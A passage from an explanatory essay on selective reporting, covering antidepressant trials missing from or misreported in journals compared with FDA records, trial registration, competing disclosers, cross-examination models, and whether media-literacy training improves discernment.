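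A listener can ask what would have been published if a trial had not gone well. Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not judge positive, 11 became positive articles. Positive trials were about 3.2 times as likely to lead to a positive article, so a positive article is useful but far from conclusive evidence that the trial went well. Of the 48 positive articles, 37 (77%) reported trials that the FDA also judged positive.

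The right direct question was whether the drug had beaten the placebo on the outcome named in advance. For those 11 articles, the answer was no. Two of them reported the disappointing result after a better one, and nine left it out. If asked a vaguer question, such as whether the trial had found any benefit, the author could have answered with the better result. Readers could not easily spot the substitution because few articles identified a primary outcome.

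Doctors would have learned the most by asking how many trials there were. Of the 23 trials that were never published, 22 were not positive. If a doctor knew that a trial existed but could find no article about it, the missing article favoured a disappointing result by about 23 to 1. A doctor who did not know about the trial could learn nothing from its absence. Discounting every drug by the same amount would not have worked either, because the share of trials missing ranged from none for fluoxetine to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

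The FDA was the source with a different agenda. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, in standard deviations. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the journals inflated it by about a third. For single drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. Still, every drug beat the placebo when they combined all its trials. Doctors who trusted the journals overestimated how well the drugs worked, but a doctor who dismissed the whole literature as marketing would have made a worse mistake by underestimating them.

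The count of missing trials is probably a little too high, because Turner and colleagues left out articles that covered several trials at once. The study also looked only at whether the drugs worked, not at their side effects.

### The newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. These had 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Half of the trials were positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared accurately, six did not appear and two appeared only in a misleading form. The share of disappointing trials that journals reported accurately was thus 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up puts the older figure at 4 of 37 trials, where the original paper had 3 of 36.)

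Five of the six missing trials tested one drug, vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals would have found two trials of it, both positive, while the FDA had seven. The drug's average effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's records.

The two misleading reports concerned trials of desvenlafaxine, and they resemble a palter. Neither trial had found a significant benefit, and by the FDA's figures the two combined did not show one either. The sponsor's researchers published the trials only as a combined analysis, and they used a different method of handling dropouts that made the combined result significant. The abstract reported the combined result. The separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section, where a reader who asked how each trial had done alone could have found them.

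Across the four drugs, the average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 at the FDA, about half the inflation of the older group. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so this comparison leaves out much of what companies had reason to hide. Turner and colleagues found no selective reporting by either method for the two drugs approved in 2013. Four drugs are a small sample, though, and whether a company publishes one failed trial probably depends on what it does with its others.

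### What trial registration changes

Registration means listing a trial in a public database, ideally before it starts, together with the outcome it will measure. This puts the number of trials on record before anyone knows which ones the sponsor will want to mention. It also lets readers check whether an article has replaced the registered outcome with a more flattering one.

The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it much until leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations then rose by 73% within five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a trial covered by the present rules must be registered within 21 days of enrolling its first patient, and a summary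 of the results must follow within 12 months of the end of data collection on the main outcome.

The timing fits the improvement in the newer antidepressants. It also fits Oostrom's finding that the advantage of sponsored trials has shrunk since 2005, as reported in HT World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*. But antidepressant makers also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over missing trials in the same years, and Turner and colleagues accept that these might have changed the companies' behaviour without any new rules.

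Many sponsors still don't comply. The FDA (2026) said in a press release that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting rules had no results on the register. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders covering more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It has seldom gone further. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. Only about half of the trials that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 2019 and 2022 had results posted on time, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*.

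The 29.6% figure doesn't show how many of the missing results were bad. The FDA's commissioner blamed companies that suppress bad results, but some sponsors are merely slow or disorganised, which makes it harder to infer a bad result from a missing one. Among the older antidepressants, disappointing trials were 23 times as likely as positive ones to have no published article, because almost every good result appeared. If a third of the positive trials had also gone unpublished through neglect, disappointing trials would have been less than twice as likely to be missing.

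The law's requirements also don't cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register, including early-phase drug trials and observational studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Some journals go further than registration by offering Registered Reports. Before a study is run, they review its question and methods and provisionally decide whether to publish it. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few of the major medical journals did.

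### When opponents bring out the truth

Another remedy, used by courts and parliaments, is to let people with opposed interests argue in front of whoever has to decide. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works if the parties can hide evidence but not forge it. A sophisticated listener who knows the subject and the parties' preferences may not need competition because, by the unravelling argument, even a lone speaker has to disclose. An unsophisticated or ill-informed listener does need help, but competition alone does not always provide enough.

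All the facts come out when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this happens if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Suppose the sponsor and the rival can each show as many of the three patients' records as they like. The sponsor shows every success and the rival shows every failure, so even a listener who takes both at face value learns all the facts.

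That party must also be able to prove the truth. If each side may show only one record, a sponsor with two successes wants to prove both but cannot, so the listener cannot tell two successes from one. The table gives the average probability that a well-informed listener assigns to the truth about the drug after one trial.

| Who shows records | Average probability of the truth |
|---|---|
| Sponsor alone, one record | 62% |
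| Sponsor and rival, one record each | 69% |
| Informative speaker, one record | 74% |
| Sponsor and rival, two records each | 76% |

The opponents reveal everything about the three patients when each shares two records, but when each shares only one, they are less useful to a listener than a single speaker who wants to inform.

Opponents may also both leave something out. Two companies arguing over whose antidepressant is better have no reason to mention that a cheap alternative works as well as either. In other cases, the party who wants the truth known may not have the evidence. A rival manufacturer would have gained from publicising vilazodone's failed trials, but companies don't normally have their competitors' data.

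Later theory has not settled how much competition helps in general. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that competition never leaves the listener worse off when the parties can prove anything true and disclosure has no drawbacks for them. Disclosure often does have drawbacks, however. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the example of a drinks company that would reveal its recipe to competitors by listing its ingredients. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some earlier models in which competition reduces disclosure and others in which it increases it.

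### When cross-examination helps

An opponent without contrary evidence can still question the speaker. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth, though he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents a model that explains both remarks.

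In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each search for evidence, which takes effort. They can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In the numerical example, half of all cases contain only one piece of evidence, which favors the side that is in the right 70% of the time. The other half also contain a second piece, which is conclusive. If the first piece helps the plaintiff and the second hurts, a plaintiff who finds both shows only the first. If the defendant has not found the second piece, the defendant's lawyer can only question the plaintiff and try to convince the judge that the plaintiff is withholding something. The questioning exposes some plaintiffs who are, but it also makes some who are not look as if they are. The plaintiff's lawyer may then try to repair the damage with further questions, called re-examination.

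| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Questioning discredits a plaintiff who withheld evidence | – | 85% | 55% |
| Questioning discredits a plaintiff who withheld nothing | – | 44% | 5% |
| Judge decides correctly | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

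Cross-examination alone makes the judge's decisions worse. The defendant's lawyer wants to win, so they choose the line of questioning that plaintiffs are most likely to fail, as long as a failure is still just enough to change the judge's mind. A failure therefore leaves the judge evenly balanced between the two sides, and the questioning corrects some errors in the plaintiff's favour but adds offsetting errors in the defendant's. Both sides also search less, because the plaintiff is less likely to win with what a search turns up and the defendant can rely on questioning instead.

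Re-examination rescues most of the honest plaintiffs and some dishonest ones, and on balance the judge learns more. The gain over no questioning is small in this example and is not guaranteed. With a different test, in which suspicious-looking answers are more common, the judge decides correctly 71.7% of the time with cross-examination alone and 76.0% when re-examination is added, still below the 76.8% with no questioning.

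Fluet and Lanzi show that cross-examination followed by re-examination leads to the same outcome as questioning by a neutral judge with access to the same tests. An ordinary listener, like the judge, usually has no side to defend. But the listener risks acting like the defendant's lawyer, asking questions designed to catch the speaker out and stopping as soon as an answer sounds bad. A listener who lets the speaker explain the bad answer will be fooled a little more often, but will wrongly condemn far fewer honest people.

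### What asking costs

All of this takes time. Turner and his coauthors had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews of the eight oldest drugs from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched several databases and contacted the manufacturers, eventually by certified letter. No doctor could do this for every prescription, which is a good argument for having regulators and the people who run registers ask on everyone's behalf.

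A listener can save effort by asking only when the answer could change a decision. Suppose a doctor will prescribe the drug from the three-patient trial if it is more than 60% likely to be good. That probability is 84% if the speaker wants to inform and 63% if the speaker wants to persuade, so the doctor would prescribe either way and doesn't need to ask which. But if a speaker who wants to persuade had ten patients to choose from, the probability falls to 51%, so asking about the number of patients could change the decision.

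Questions can also offend honest speakers, who may take them as accusations. Some may stop volunteering information, much as the plaintiffs in Fluet and Lanzi's model search less when they expect hostile questioning. Questions are less insulting when everyone has to answer them. For example, a sponsor has little reason to resent registering a trial when every other sponsor must register too.

The most serious drawback is that listeners may come to distrust all speakers alike. In the calculations for repeated reports, a listener who was certain that an honest speaker was biased did little better than a coin toss at recognising a good drug.

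### Whether training and warnings help

Teaching people to be vigilant could make them better at telling good information from bad, or it could just make them believe less of everything. Suppose people rate true news stories at 70 out of 100 for accuracy and false ones at 40. A warning that lowers both ratings by ten points protects them from some falsehoods, but the gap between the ratings, which researchers call discernment, is still 30 points.

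People already doubt true stories more often than they believe false ones, at least in experiments on news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true stories as more accurate than false ones by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from making them doubt false news further.

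Training in media literacy, which teaches people how to judge news and its sources, seems to improve discernment on average. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combines 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and finds that training improved discernment by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27. If training had only made people more distrustful in general, discernment should not have improved. Not every intervention works, however. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, warnings did not improve discernment overall, and some participants came to doubt accurate information, depending on how much they had trusted the media beforehand. *Effects of a News Literacy Video on News Literacy Perceptions* (2025) likewise cautions that such a video may protect viewers from misinformation at the expense of high-quality information.

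These studies compare true stories with false ones, so we can learn little from them about palters. A palter would count as a true story, and a participant who had learned to distrust it would score *worse* on discernment. Training people to spot falsehoods might even help palterers, because their statements turn out to be true when checked.

Better evidence comes from Enke's experiment, in which a hint about the hidden numbers made people's estimates more accurate. Participants who had guessed "above" saw numbers that were too high on the whole, and those who had guessed "below" saw numbers that were too low. A participant could work out which way to adjust by thinking about the missing numbers, but not simply by becoming more doubtful. The hint was about a computer that followed a known rule, and nobody has shown that a similar hint would work as well for a sponsor's announcement.
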